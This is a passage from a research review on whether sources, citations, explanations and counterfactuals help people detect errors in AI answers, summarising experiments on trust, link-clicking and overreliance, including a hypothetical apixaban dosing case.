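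Without an explanation, sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The two effects differed significantly (*p* = 0.002), so sources did more than make people warier. With an explanation, though, sources raised error detection by only about 6 percentage points, from 17.2% to 23.1%. Kim and colleagues did not test that gain separately, but they found no significant evidence that explanations changed the effect of sources.

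People caught the largest share of errors when they saw sources without an explanation, and the researchers conclude that this is the most effective way to reduce overreliance. But *d′* was almost the same with and without the explanation, so people seem to have caught most of the extra errors because they were more cautious in general.

The caution would do more harm with a more accurate AI. Suppose it gave 1,000 answers and 100 were wrong. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, removing the explanation and keeping the sources would help them catch about 9 more errors but lead them to reject nearly 60 more right answers. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than 6.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Kim and colleagues also warn that sources alone could lower overall accuracy when the model is much more accurate than its users.

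### Who opened the links

Each of the 308 participants saw four responses with sources. 189 people never clicked on a link, 74 clicked in one, two or three of the responses, and 45 clicked in all four. Overall, participants opened a link in 25.8% of the responses with sources. They clicked slightly less often when the response also included an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086).

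| Use of sources | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources offered | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources offered, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People who opened a source tended to judge answers better, but they chose whether to open it, so they may simply have been more careful. Surprisingly, they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

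The way Kim and colleagues collected the sources may have contributed. To get sources for a wrong answer, they asked Perplexity why that answer was correct. They found that the resulting pages were real and relevant and tended to be accurate, though they couldn't check every statement. Such a page can still leave out the fact that would expose the error. For example, someone who wants to know Brazil's share of South America's population needs the populations of both, and a page about Brazil might give only Brazil's.

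Sources slowed people down more when the answer was wrong. Without explanations, sources added about 11 seconds to the time people spent on right answers and about 30 seconds on wrong ones, a significant difference (*p* = 0.002). In their comments, 45 participants said they overruled the AI when it disagreed with its sources.

The team had earlier watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. These participants opened sources 63.8% of the time. One was working out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT's answer was based on the wrong board size. The participant first accepted the answer, then checked the sources and found the mistake. Being watched may have encouraged participants to check sources, so the rate in the online experiment is probably closer to ordinary behaviour.

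### Contradictions inside an explanation

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to the explanation for the Brazil question, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Anyone who notices that 213 is roughly half of 430 can reject the answer without opening a source.

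Participants rejected 30.3% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent (*p* = 0.002). This resembles what Si and colleagues' participants described, and it suggests that written reasons can sometimes contain evidence that the answer is wrong. But the contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions, which may have been easier than the other nine. Users also can't count on a wrong explanation contradicting itself, since nine of the 12 did not.

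### Documents inside the interface

If people rarely follow links, a system can show the documents on the same screen instead. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Show me the evidence*, an experiment with 208 people. Each participant saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, and a percentage showing how certain the model was. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two boxes on the screen to see the documents the model had used.

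All three groups had the documents, and only the explanation varied. One group saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and the third saw neither. The explanations cited the documents by number and quoted or summarised the relevant parts.

| Explanation | Opened every document | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts not used | *d′* |
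|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 72.8% | 64.5% | 0.98 |
| Of the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 60.5% | 0.98 |
| Of the certainty | 55% | 71.4% | 67.9% | 1.03 |

The written explanations led people to open fewer documents, but the three groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Warren and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how often they used the AI's verdicts (*p* = 0.164), or in how much that use depended on whether the verdict was right. Perhaps the explanations showed people which parts mattered, so they needed to open fewer documents.

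Warren and colleagues also conclude that access to evidence enabled participants to judge the AI successfully. Their experiment can't establish this because it had no group without the documents, and participants might have done just as well with only the claim and the verdict. The results also can't be compared directly with Kim and colleagues' much lower error detection rates, because the two studies used different questions and asked participants to make different decisions.

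Participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Someone who was merely unsure would choose more research, which carried no penalty in the experiment. When the AI's verdict was wrong, that choice counted as rejecting it, even if the person had found no error. The researchers had originally asked whether each claim was true or false, but people in early trials read the documents and ignored the AI. Changing the question and limiting people to five minutes per claim turned their attention back to the AI's verdict.

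The study has weaker evidence for another of its conclusions, that explanations need not increase overreliance when people can see the evidence. People who read an explanation of the verdict used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts, while people who read none used 35.5%. This 4-point gap may be due to chance, but it is nearly as large as the 4.6-point increase in acceptance of wrong answers that explanations without sources caused in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The study was too small to show that the documents cancelled this effect.

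Having the documents in front of them did not stop participants from following an uninformative certainty score. The researchers balanced the claims so that high scores were equally likely for right and wrong verdicts, but participants still used 62.6% of the verdicts with high scores and 46.5% of those with low ones.

### Evidence without a verdict

A Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to separating the effect of the documents from the effect of the advice. Crowdworkers checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers compared ten versions of this help, some with steps hidden.

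They concentrated on the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, where the assistant was least confident. The assistant alone judged 60.5% of these correctly, while the majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3%. These sentences are a demanding test because an assistant that does worse than its users could easily mislead them.

Showing only the search results and selected quotations helped people when the assistant was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Versions that also showed the assistant's verdict, reasoning or confidence led people to rely on it too much. All the versions came from the same assistant, so the difference can't be due to one group having better evidence.

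In the best arrangement, the AI judged the sentences it was confident about, and people who could see the evidence judged the other 280. Together they reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the people had no help, which is an example of complementary performance. These figures imply that people with the evidence were right on about 85% of the 280 difficult sentences.

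Hiding the verdict is a drawback for ordinary users, who generally want an answer. In the apixaban case, such an assistant would show the doctor the label's criteria and the patient's three values, and leave her to work out the dose. Jain and colleagues' result supports that design over one that adds a verdict. But it doesn't show that evidence would help someone who has already read "5 mg" catch the error, because the people who benefited had not seen the assistant's verdict.

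As raters gained experience, the evidence also stopped helping them, and the versions that revealed more of the assistant's judgment made them perform worse. An hour-long experiment may therefore overstate how much source documents help someone who checks AI output every day.

### The cost of checking

To check an answer against a document, a user has to open the document, find the relevant part, read it and compare it with the answer. Placement mainly affects opening the document and finding the relevant part, while length affects reading and comparing.

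In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a source spent 2.11 minutes on the question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who did not. Everyone received $3.75 whether or not their answers were right, so people who wanted to finish quickly could reasonably ignore the links.

Warren and colleagues also paid participants a flat fee, but only three of their 208 participants never opened a document, whereas 61% of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link. The obvious explanation is that Warren and colleagues' participants only had to open a box, which takes less effort than leaving the page. Warren and colleagues suggest two other reasons. The explanations mentioned the documents, and fact-checking may have seemed more important than answering trivia. They doubt the second reason because people in an earlier study clicked on only about 7% of sources, even for health questions.

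The questionnaire may also have reminded participants to look at the evidence, because after every claim it asked which information they had used and listed "evidence" among the options. A proper test of placement would give people the same documents either as links or as boxes on the screen and keep everything else the same.

A link can also fail to show what the AI saw. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that searches a property website for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent enters the city, applies a student filter and sorts by price before it reports an address. Someone who follows an ordinary link may see the page without those settings and have to repeat the search to check the answer.

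A complete record of the agent's actions would include the missing settings, but they would be hard to find. In 96 such tasks, the agents took about 12 steps on average, and only about three contained anything a user would need to check the answer. *HANSEL* picks out the relevant pages, restores the filters and search terms, and highlights the evidence, so a user could see at once that the agent had searched the wrong city. In a test with 14 people, it significantly reduced the time they needed to check answers. The researchers measured time only on tasks that people completed correctly, so this result doesn't show that people caught more errors.

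Highlighting can speed up reading within a single answer. *HoT* (2025) highlights the facts in a model's reasoning that come from the question, and it tested the highlights by removing them from some responses without changing the words. With a two-minute limit, people took about 47 seconds to judge a response with highlights and 62 seconds without. Because the highlighted facts came from the question, people could use them to check whether the model had used the question properly, but not whether an outside claim was true.

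The length of the passages was probably a serious obstacle for Si and colleagues' participants. Ten passages of 188 words come to about 1,900 words, which would take nearly eight minutes to read at a typical 240 words a minute. People spent about two and a half minutes on each claim, so most can't have read everything. The screen showed only the first passage in full, and people had to click to see the rest, so many probably never saw evidence that was in, say, the seventh passage.

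Shorter quotations reduce this burden. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes citing only part of a sentence, because a cited paragraph often contains much irrelevant text. The model must then find the right words, which is harder than finding the right document. In one comparison from *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), a change of method raised a model's score for locating the exact passage from about 6 to 24 out of 100, while its score for choosing the right document fell from 58 to 49.

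Quotations can also be inexact or too short. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked language models clinical questions and required them to support their answers with word-for-word quotations from medical guidelines. Claude Haiku 4.5 met this requirement only 24.9% of the time, largely because it did not copy the text exactly. Claude Opus 5 copied accurately but did not include enough context to fully support its claims.

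An accurate quotation can still mislead if it leaves out context. For example, a model could quote the apixaban label's statement that most patients take 5 mg twice daily and link to the right document, but omit the three criteria for a lower dose. A doctor could check the quotation in a few seconds, find that it was genuine, and still give the wrong dose to a patient who needs the lower one. A slightly longer quotation that included the criteria would take a little more time to read, but it would expose the error.

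## What happens when cited evidence is unread, irrelevant or false?

Citations make people trust AI answers slightly more, although most people never open them. In the largest experiment, replacing one of an answer's links with a broken or irrelevant one made no detectable difference to trust. But the main experiments measured trust, not error detection, so they can't show how many more wrong answers people accept because of citations.

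### Something to check or a sign of credibility

A citation can give the user something to compare with the answer, as the drug label does in the apixaban case. It can also make the answer seem more credible. Someone who sees a link to a medical journal may assume that the answer has a sound basis and feel less need to check it. These two effects should show up differently in the data.

| Measure | If people use citations to check | If citations only signal credibility |
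|---|---|---|
| Trust | Rises with good citations and falls with irrelevant or false ones | Rises with any citation |
| Clicks | People open links, especially when they have doubts | People rarely open links |
| Error detection | Rises, mainly among people who open links | Stays the same or falls |

When adding good citations raises trust, readers may have examined the citations or may have simply noticed that they were there. Irrelevant citations are a better test of which happened, because they don't support the answer but look the same as good ones until someone examines them.

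In Kim and colleagues' study, even participants who never opened a link caught slightly more wrong answers than people who had no links. These results count against the idea that unread links always make people careless, although participants chose for themselves whether to click.

### Real and random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) compared real citations with random ones in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In March 2024, they invited 303 people to a website where each could ask ten questions on any subject. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, wrote the answers, and the website cut them to three sentences. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

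Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five, shown as small numbers after the answer. For 110 people, the citations were real web pages that a Google search had matched to the answer. For another 87, they were pages the search had found for earlier participants' questions.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Trust was significantly higher with either one or five citations than with none, but the difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that real citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with real ones.

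The experiment gives good evidence that real citations raise trust, but only weak evidence for the abstract's claim that random ones do too. The two estimates above imply that random citations raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citations. That is little more than the standard error would be if all 3,040 ratings were independent. Each person gave about ten ratings, so the true standard error is probably larger.

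Participants checked citations on 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. A check meant only moving the mouse over a citation's number, which revealed the web address, so the data do not show whether anyone read a cited page. Of the people who saw five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Some of these checks may have been accidental, which is more likely with five numbers than with one.

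When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (averages of 7.55 and 7.73), and the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.38). The published test is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.6 points to a rise of about 0.2. These results fit the idea that looking at an irrelevant citation removes the trust it would have added, but they can't establish it.

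### Does checking lower trust, or does distrust lead to checking?

Ding and colleagues found that people gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but participants chose which ones to check. The researchers drew on the philosopher Annette Baier's view that trusting someone means watching them less closely. On that view, a user who already has doubts checks more.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a user rates the 70% of answers that look sound 8.5 and the 30% that look doubtful 6.5. The user checks 5% of the sound-looking answers and 20% of the doubtful ones, and checking never changes a rating. The checked answers would still average 7.2 and the unchecked ones 8.0.

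Participants did not trust later answers any less after looking at a random citation, but people with random citations checked less often overall. They couldn't have known before checking that their citations were random, because the citation numbers looked the same. Perhaps some stopped checking after they found an irrelevant address.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly choosing which sources to open automatically beside each answer, provided the researchers knew which answers were right. Ding and colleagues let people ask anything and did not measure error detection. The website also chose random citations without regard to whether the answer was right, so an irrelevant link was no sign of a wrong answer. Someone who rejected an answer because of such a link would have become warier without getting better at spotting errors.

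### Faulty links in AI search

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested how links affect trust among 4,927 US adults in spring 2024. Participants read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, taken from AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates above its search results. They rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on 7-point scales, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into one trust score.

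One group of 785 people saw the answers with clickable links, and another group of 814 saw the same answers without them. Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answers by 0.12 points. Both increases were statistically significant but very small.

Li and Aral tested faulty links by making altered versions of seven answers. Five each had one broken link, and the other two each had one link to an irrelevant page. Each person in the group with links saw three altered answers and four unaltered ones.

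| Comparison | Change in trust | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Links compared with no links | +0.091 | 0.020 |
| One faulty link compared with all links working | −0.021 | 0.014 |
| One broken link only | −0.021 | 0.017 |
| One irrelevant link only | −0.009 | 0.066 |

None of the faulty links changed trust significantly. The combined estimate suggests that one faulty link removed at most about half of the gain from having links. The evidence on irrelevant links is much less precise, because only two answers had them.

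Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the altered answers could still contain working links. A user who opened one of those would have had no reason to become suspicious. Users might have trusted an answer less if all its links were false.

Two of the nine answers already had faulty citations when the researchers collected them. The answer on how governments fight inflation included policies for the opposite problem, falling prices, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". A careful reader could have seen the mistake from that title, yet adding links significantly raised trust in the answer. This is the closest the study came to testing whether people catch errors, and the result fits the view that citations signal credibility. But this is only one answer, and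 links did not significantly raise trust in the other faulty one, about vaccines.

Participants with links spent about six seconds longer and made 0.33 more clicks per page. This count includes all clicks, even those on the rating scales. If every extra click had opened a link, participants would have opened about one link for every three answers.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found similar results among people asking their own questions. It used 12,652 votes from a website where users compared answers from two unnamed AI systems that could search the web. Users tended to prefer the answer with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim beside it.

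The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score and predicts the chance that it wins from the difference between the two scores:

P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*score*₁ − *score*₂)).

Users seemed to value irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one that scored one unit higher for irrelevant citations, on the researchers' scale, would have a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

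This analysis was correlational, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. Users also preferred answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, but tended not to prefer those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues examined rejected answers that cited Wikipedia and suggested that its long articles often didn't address the question directly or lacked recent information. So some users may have paid attention to which sites an answer cited, even if they didn't notice whether the pages supported it.

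### How often people open links

In ordinary use, people may open links much less often than participants in experiments do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. Google showed an AI Overview for about 18% of their searches. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

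They also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was an overview, in 8% of visits compared with 15%. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one. Both differences remained significant after the researchers adjusted for question type and individual habits, although they caution that the data can't show cause and effect.

The 1% figure has some limits. The researchers counted only the first three sources, and they retrieved the overviews in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March. On a phone, Google might also hide the sources until the user taps "Show more". And many searches matter too little for anyone to check the answer.

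People report clicking more often than this, at least from chatbots. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of people across 27 countries and territories say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. That is more than four in ten of the 9% who use chatbots for news. In a British Ipsos survey that Reeves (2026) describes in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. People may overstate how careful they are, and the surveys cover different products from the browsing data.

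Some of these clicks do seem to come from doubt. The Reuters Institute found that chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news. But the most common reason, given by 51% of the chatbot users who clicked, was to get more detail.

Researchers, who might be expected to check sources more often than other people, seldom opened the papers cited in one AI tool's reports. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) covers use of Asta, an AI research assistant, from February to August 2025. One of Asta's tools writes reports with citations, and users opened a link to a cited paper in 5.5% of the reports that a language model rated as high quality and 3.8% of those it rated as low quality. If people mainly clicked to investigate suspicious claims, the lower-rated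 reports should have drawn more clicks.

Asta users could also check a claim without opening the paper, by clicking on a citation to see a card with supporting excerpts. Clicks on this evidence rose by 27% between a user's first query and their fourth. People may have learned to use the cards, but those who submitted four queries may also have been more committed from the start.

### When unread citations do more harm than good

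Low click rates matter because even a small increase in misplaced confidence can cancel the benefit of checking. Suppose people accept a share *b* of wrong answers when there are no citations. When citations are present, a share *o* of people open them, and doing so leads them to reject a share *c* of the wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. The rest accept a larger share of wrong answers, *b* + *s*, because the citations reassure them. Citations then reduce overreliance only if

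*s* < *o* × *b* × *c* / (1 − *o*).

For example, let *b* and *c* both be 50%. If 1% of people open a source, as in the browsing data, citations do more harm than good once *s* exceeds about a quarter of a percentage point. If 26% open one, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, that threshold rises to nearly 9 points. The values of *b* and *c* are invented, and nobody knows *s* for ordinary searches, though it appears to have been zero or even negative in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

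Long lists of citations make thorough checking even harder. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions from ChatGPT, Google AI Overviews and Perplexity, found a median of 10 to 12 citations per English answer on each service. Answers about medication averaged 44, although some very long lists from ChatGPT probably raised that average. Even at half a minute per citation, checking 44 would take 22 minutes.

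How often a system cites sources is also a poor guide to whether to trust it over another. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) audited six models on news questions. GPT-5 had a citation rate of 97.8% but an accuracy of only 85.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate, 84.7%, and an accuracy of 93.7%. Across the six models, citation rate and accuracy were not significantly correlated. With so few models, only a very strong correlation would have been significant, and the comparison doesn't show whether a model's cited answers are more accurate than its uncited ones.

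### Four ways a citation can fail

Whether a user can discover a faulty citation by opening it depends on the fault.

| Fault | Example | Can the user catch it by opening the link? |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A link to an invented guideline | Usually, and at once |
| The source does not support the claim | A page about deflation cited for advice on inflation | Yes, if the user reads enough to see the mismatch |
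| The source supports only part of the claim | A vaccine recommendation with the wrong age range | Only by comparing each part of the claim with the source |
| The source is itself wrong | A hospital web page with an outdated dosing rule | Not from that page alone, unless the user already knows better |

A missing source is the easiest fault to notice, but it is a reason to look for another source rather than proof that the answer is wrong. The page may have moved since the AI system found it, and an answer can be right even if its citation is invented. People who reject every answer with a broken link will therefore reject some correct ones.

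Some citations that don't support a claim are easier to spot than others. Some of the random pages in Ding and colleagues' experiment would have been obviously irrelevant to anyone who opened them. In *Search Arena*, some irrelevant citations led to pages only loosely related to the claim. In other cases, the AI invented a connection or drew a conclusion that differed slightly from what the page said. Catching these problems takes close reading and sometimes knowledge of the subject.

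The vaccine answer in Li and Aral's study shows how a citation can support only part of a claim. The AI Overview recommended a tetanus booster every ten years for adults aged 19 to 26, but the article it cited recommended boosters for a much wider age range. A 40-year-old who read the answer might wrongly conclude that they didn't need a booster. They could catch the mistake by opening the article, but only if they compared the ages as well as the ten-year interval.

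A source that is wrong is the most dangerous of the four problems for a careful user. Suppose a hospital's web page wrongly states that only patients over 80 need a lower dose of apixaban, and the model cites it accurately. A doctor who opens the page will find the same claim and become more confident in the wrong dose. To catch the error, she needs a second source that did not copy from the first, such as the official label. Several links help only if their sources are independent, since ten websites can repeat the same mistake.

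### A genuine quotation and a wrong dose

If the model's quotation cuts off the three criteria for a lower dose of apixaban, a slightly longer quotation is enough to include them. But sometimes the missing sentence is in another part of the document.

A different hypothetical patient with atrial fibrillation is 70 years old, weighs 80 kg, has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL and takes the antifungal drug ketoconazole. The model recommends 5 mg of apixaban twice daily and quotes the full dosing passage from the official label, including all three criteria, with a working link.

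The doctor opens the link and finds the quoted words. She then compares the three criteria with the patient's record:

- Age: 70, below the threshold of 80.
- Weight: 80 kg, above the threshold of 60 kg.
- Creatinine: 1.0 mg/dL, below the threshold of 1.5.

The patient meets none of the criteria, so 5 mg seems right. But elsewhere the label halves the dose for patients who take ketoconazole, so this patient should get 2.5 mg.

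A debater may leave out such a sentence on purpose, but a system can also omit it unintentionally. A system that searches for text supporting its answer is likely to miss text that limits the answer. Evidence cards like Asta's could have this problem, because they show excerpts that support the claim. Showing the paragraphs around the quotation would not help, since the sentence about ketoconazole is somewhere else.

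A better interface would search the whole label for everything in the patient's record, including the other drugs, and show any passage that could change the dose. The doctor would see the dosing criteria beside the patient's three values, and the sentence about ketoconazole beside the patient's prescription. She could then catch the error even if she didn't already know about the interaction.

The search should not depend on which dose the model recommended, or it could leave out the same evidence. The search could also miss ketoconazole if the record used a brand name. The screen should therefore list any drugs it could not match to the label, so the doctor knows which ones she still has to look up.

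## Do counterfactuals and answers that users can test help people catch errors?

When an AI drew its route on the maze, people accepted fewer wrong answers on the hardest mazes tested, because they could see when the route went through a wall. The evidence for counterfactuals is much weaker. In a small experiment on stroke rehabilitation, adding counterfactuals led people to reject many more wrong outputs but also more correct ones. Among the professional therapists, the two increases were almost equal.

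### Mazes with the route drawn in

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 online workers in the United States. Participants had to find the true exit of a maze from four possible exits. The mazes were easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies.

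The AI's explanation showed a legal route when its answer was right and a route through a wall when its answer was wrong, so a faulty route always meant a wrong answer. This makes the check more informative than in the maze puzzle that Fok and Weld imagined. A real system, however, could draw a bad route to the correct exit.

| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
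| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether the AI drew its route | The drawn route reduced overreliance in hard mazes |
| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | Whether the route was drawn or written out as directions | Overreliance was lower with drawn routes, in medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 286, only 31 of them new | How obvious the drawing made the mistake | Overreliance was lowest with the most obvious drawing |
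| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up for an explanation | People gave up more when mazes were harder or routes were drawn |

The paper plots most of the overreliance rates and gives the differences between groups as model estimates, which appear to be differences in log odds. The next table converts them to show how each change would affect a person who previously accepted 50% of wrong answers. The 50% is an invented starting point.

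| Change | Estimated fall in log odds (95% interval) | Wrong answers accepted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation to drawn route, easy mazes | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 46% (10% to 84%) |
| No explanation to drawn route, medium mazes | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 29% (11% to 58%) |
| No explanation to drawn route, hard mazes | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 15% (6% to 29%) |
| Written directions to drawn route, hard mazes | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 16% (7% to 33%) |
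| 1-cent to 50-cent bonus, hard mazes | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 28% (19% to 40%) |

The effect in hard mazes is large and clearly not due to chance. It appeared again in study 4, with new participants and a larger estimate (2.47). In an exploratory analysis of study 1, the drawn route also raised overall accuracy in hard mazes. Most of the AI's answers were right, so greater wariness alone would probably have lowered accuracy.

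The finding for easy mazes is less certain. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would make no difference there and count the prediction as confirmed, but the interval for the effect runs from a large benefit to a large harm, so the study could not have detected either. People relied on the AI far less in easy mazes than in medium ones, which left few mistakes to compare.

Study 2 shows that the form of the evidence matters. It gave the route as written steps, such as "left, up, right", instead of a drawing. Participants could still check the answer by tracing the steps through the maze themselves, but overreliance was no lower than with no explanation. The researchers recruited the 170 people with written directions separately and compared them with people from study 1, so the groups did not take part at the same time.

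Study 3 was exploratory and had no preregistered hypotheses. It added only 31 people, all with hard mazes. The drawn route stopped at the wall for 16 of them and continued in blue after the wall for the other 15. None of those 15 accepted a wrong answer. They probably saw three wrong answers each, or 45 in all. Even if those judgments were independent, zero out of 45 is compatible with a true acceptance rate of about 6%.

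The blue line also meant that people had to do little of the checking themselves. To change the colour at the right place, a system has to detect that its own route is illegal, and a system that could do this could withhold the answer instead. The result shows that people act on an error once somebody marks it, but it is little evidence of whether they would find an unmarked one.

### When checking is worth the effort

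Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results by proposing that people choose whichever option seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. People can rely on the AI, which takes no effort, or they can solve the task alone or check the AI's answer. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier. Explanations can't save much effort in an easy maze, which takes little effort anyway, and written directions save almost none in a hard maze.

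A simple inequality expresses the idea. Checking is worthwhile if

*w* × *q* × *G* > *C*,

where *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, *q* is the chance that a check turns a wrong answer into a right one, *G* is the gain from being right and *C* is the cost of the check.

In Study 4, the AI made mistakes in about 20% of mazes. The studies usually paid $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. If a check always succeeds, a 1-cent bonus makes it worth 0.2 cents on average, the pay for 0.6 seconds of work. A 50-cent bonus makes it worth 10 cents, the pay for 30 seconds. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, a check with the 50-cent bonus would be worth just 1.5 seconds' pay. On this account, a more accurate AI gives its users less reason to check each answer, unless a mistake has serious consequences.

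Money is not the only thing people weigh. Participants in the first three studies earned no bonus for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to check, yet the drawn routes still helped. Some said they enjoyed the mazes. A red line through a wall may also be hard to miss, so people may have noticed it without deciding to look. The payment result is better evidence that people choose how much to check, because the mazes and explanations were of the same kind at both levels of pay.

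Making the check easier seems to have mattered more than raising the bonus. In study 4, the estimated effect of drawing the route was 2.47, compared with 0.93 for making the bonus 50 times as large.

Study 5 measured how much people valued explanations. Participants repeatedly chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for a smaller payment, which changed with their choices. They valued the drawn route about 19 credits (roughly 2 cents) more than written directions. This difference supports the claim that people value easier checking, but it does not measure whether they catch errors.

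All the support for the account comes from mazes. The researchers had earlier started two experiments in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia, with the passage containing the AI's answer highlighted. The effects did not look large, and the researchers stopped both experiments early. They suggest that five paragraphs were too easy to skim, and at least 17 of 57 people in one group described skimming, scanning or searching. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

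Few real tasks have a check as quick as following a line. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos points out that developers have few explanation methods that take much less work to verify than doing the task, and says "maybe we need to build some."

### What a counterfactual gives the user to check

Some counterfactuals show only what would flip the model's output. For example, an AI system that scores how well stroke patients move gave one patient the top score of 2 for range of motion. It added that the score would fall to 0 if a shoulder measurement fell to 0.65 and an elbow measurement fell to 0.19. This matches a therapist's expectation that less movement means a lower score, but it doesn't help her decide whether this patient deserves a 2. She still has to watch the video of the patient, as she would have without the counterfactual.

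Users can check other counterfactuals against something they already know. Suppose an app estimates whether people are over the alcohol limit for driving. It reports that Mary, who weighs 60 kg, is under the limit but would have been over it at 75 kg. The same drinks generally produce a lower concentration of alcohol in a heavier person, so the app has the effect of weight backwards. A user can notice this error without being able to calculate Mary's blood alcohol. The error is a good reason not to rely on the app when deciding whether to let Mary drive, though it does not prove that she is over the limit.

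This check works only for errors that reverse the direction of an effect. If the app set the limit two drinks too high, every counterfactual about drinks and weight would still show the effect in the right direction. A sensible counterfactual is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

An interactive what-if tool lets users change the inputs themselves. In the apixaban case, suppose the doctor has forgotten the dosing rule but remembers that frail patients with poor kidney function often need less. She enters an imaginary patient who is 95, weighs 40 kg and has a creatinine of 2.4 mg/dL. The model again recommends 5 mg. The factors that should lower the dose don't seem to affect the recommendation, so she looks up the label.

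If the model had recommended 2.5 mg for the imaginary patient, she would have learned little about the real one, because the model's thresholds could still be wrong. The tool has an advantage over a ready-made counterfactual because she chooses what to try. A system that picks its own counterfactual may happen to pick one where the model behaves well. But she has to think up a revealing case herself, and the cost-benefit account suggests that many users will not make that effort.

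A chatbot could reduce that effort by suggesting changes and explaining their consequences, but users would then need to check its explanations too. *Show Me How* (2025) studied counterfactuals with a chatbot of this kind. It did not directly measure overreliance, but the behaviour of novices, who knew little about the faults of language models, suggested that they tended to rely on the chatbot too much. Better-informed users were more cautious.

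### Stroke patients and wrong scores

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, tested counterfactuals with the movement-scoring system. Seven therapists and ten people with no experience in stroke rehabilitation watched videos of patients lifting a hand to the mouth, as if drinking. They scored how far the patient could move and whether other parts of the body, such as the trunk, compensated for weakness. They first scored the movements on their own, then saw the AI's score and could change theirs.

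Each participant used two versions of the system. One showed the three measurements that most influenced the AI, and the other also gave counterfactuals in text. With each version, participants judged three right outputs and five wrong ones.

The abstract reports that counterfactuals reduced overreliance on wrong outputs by 21%. That figure comes from 29 out of all 136 decisions made with each version, including those where the AI was right, and it is the net gain in right decisions. The detailed counts separate the two effects:

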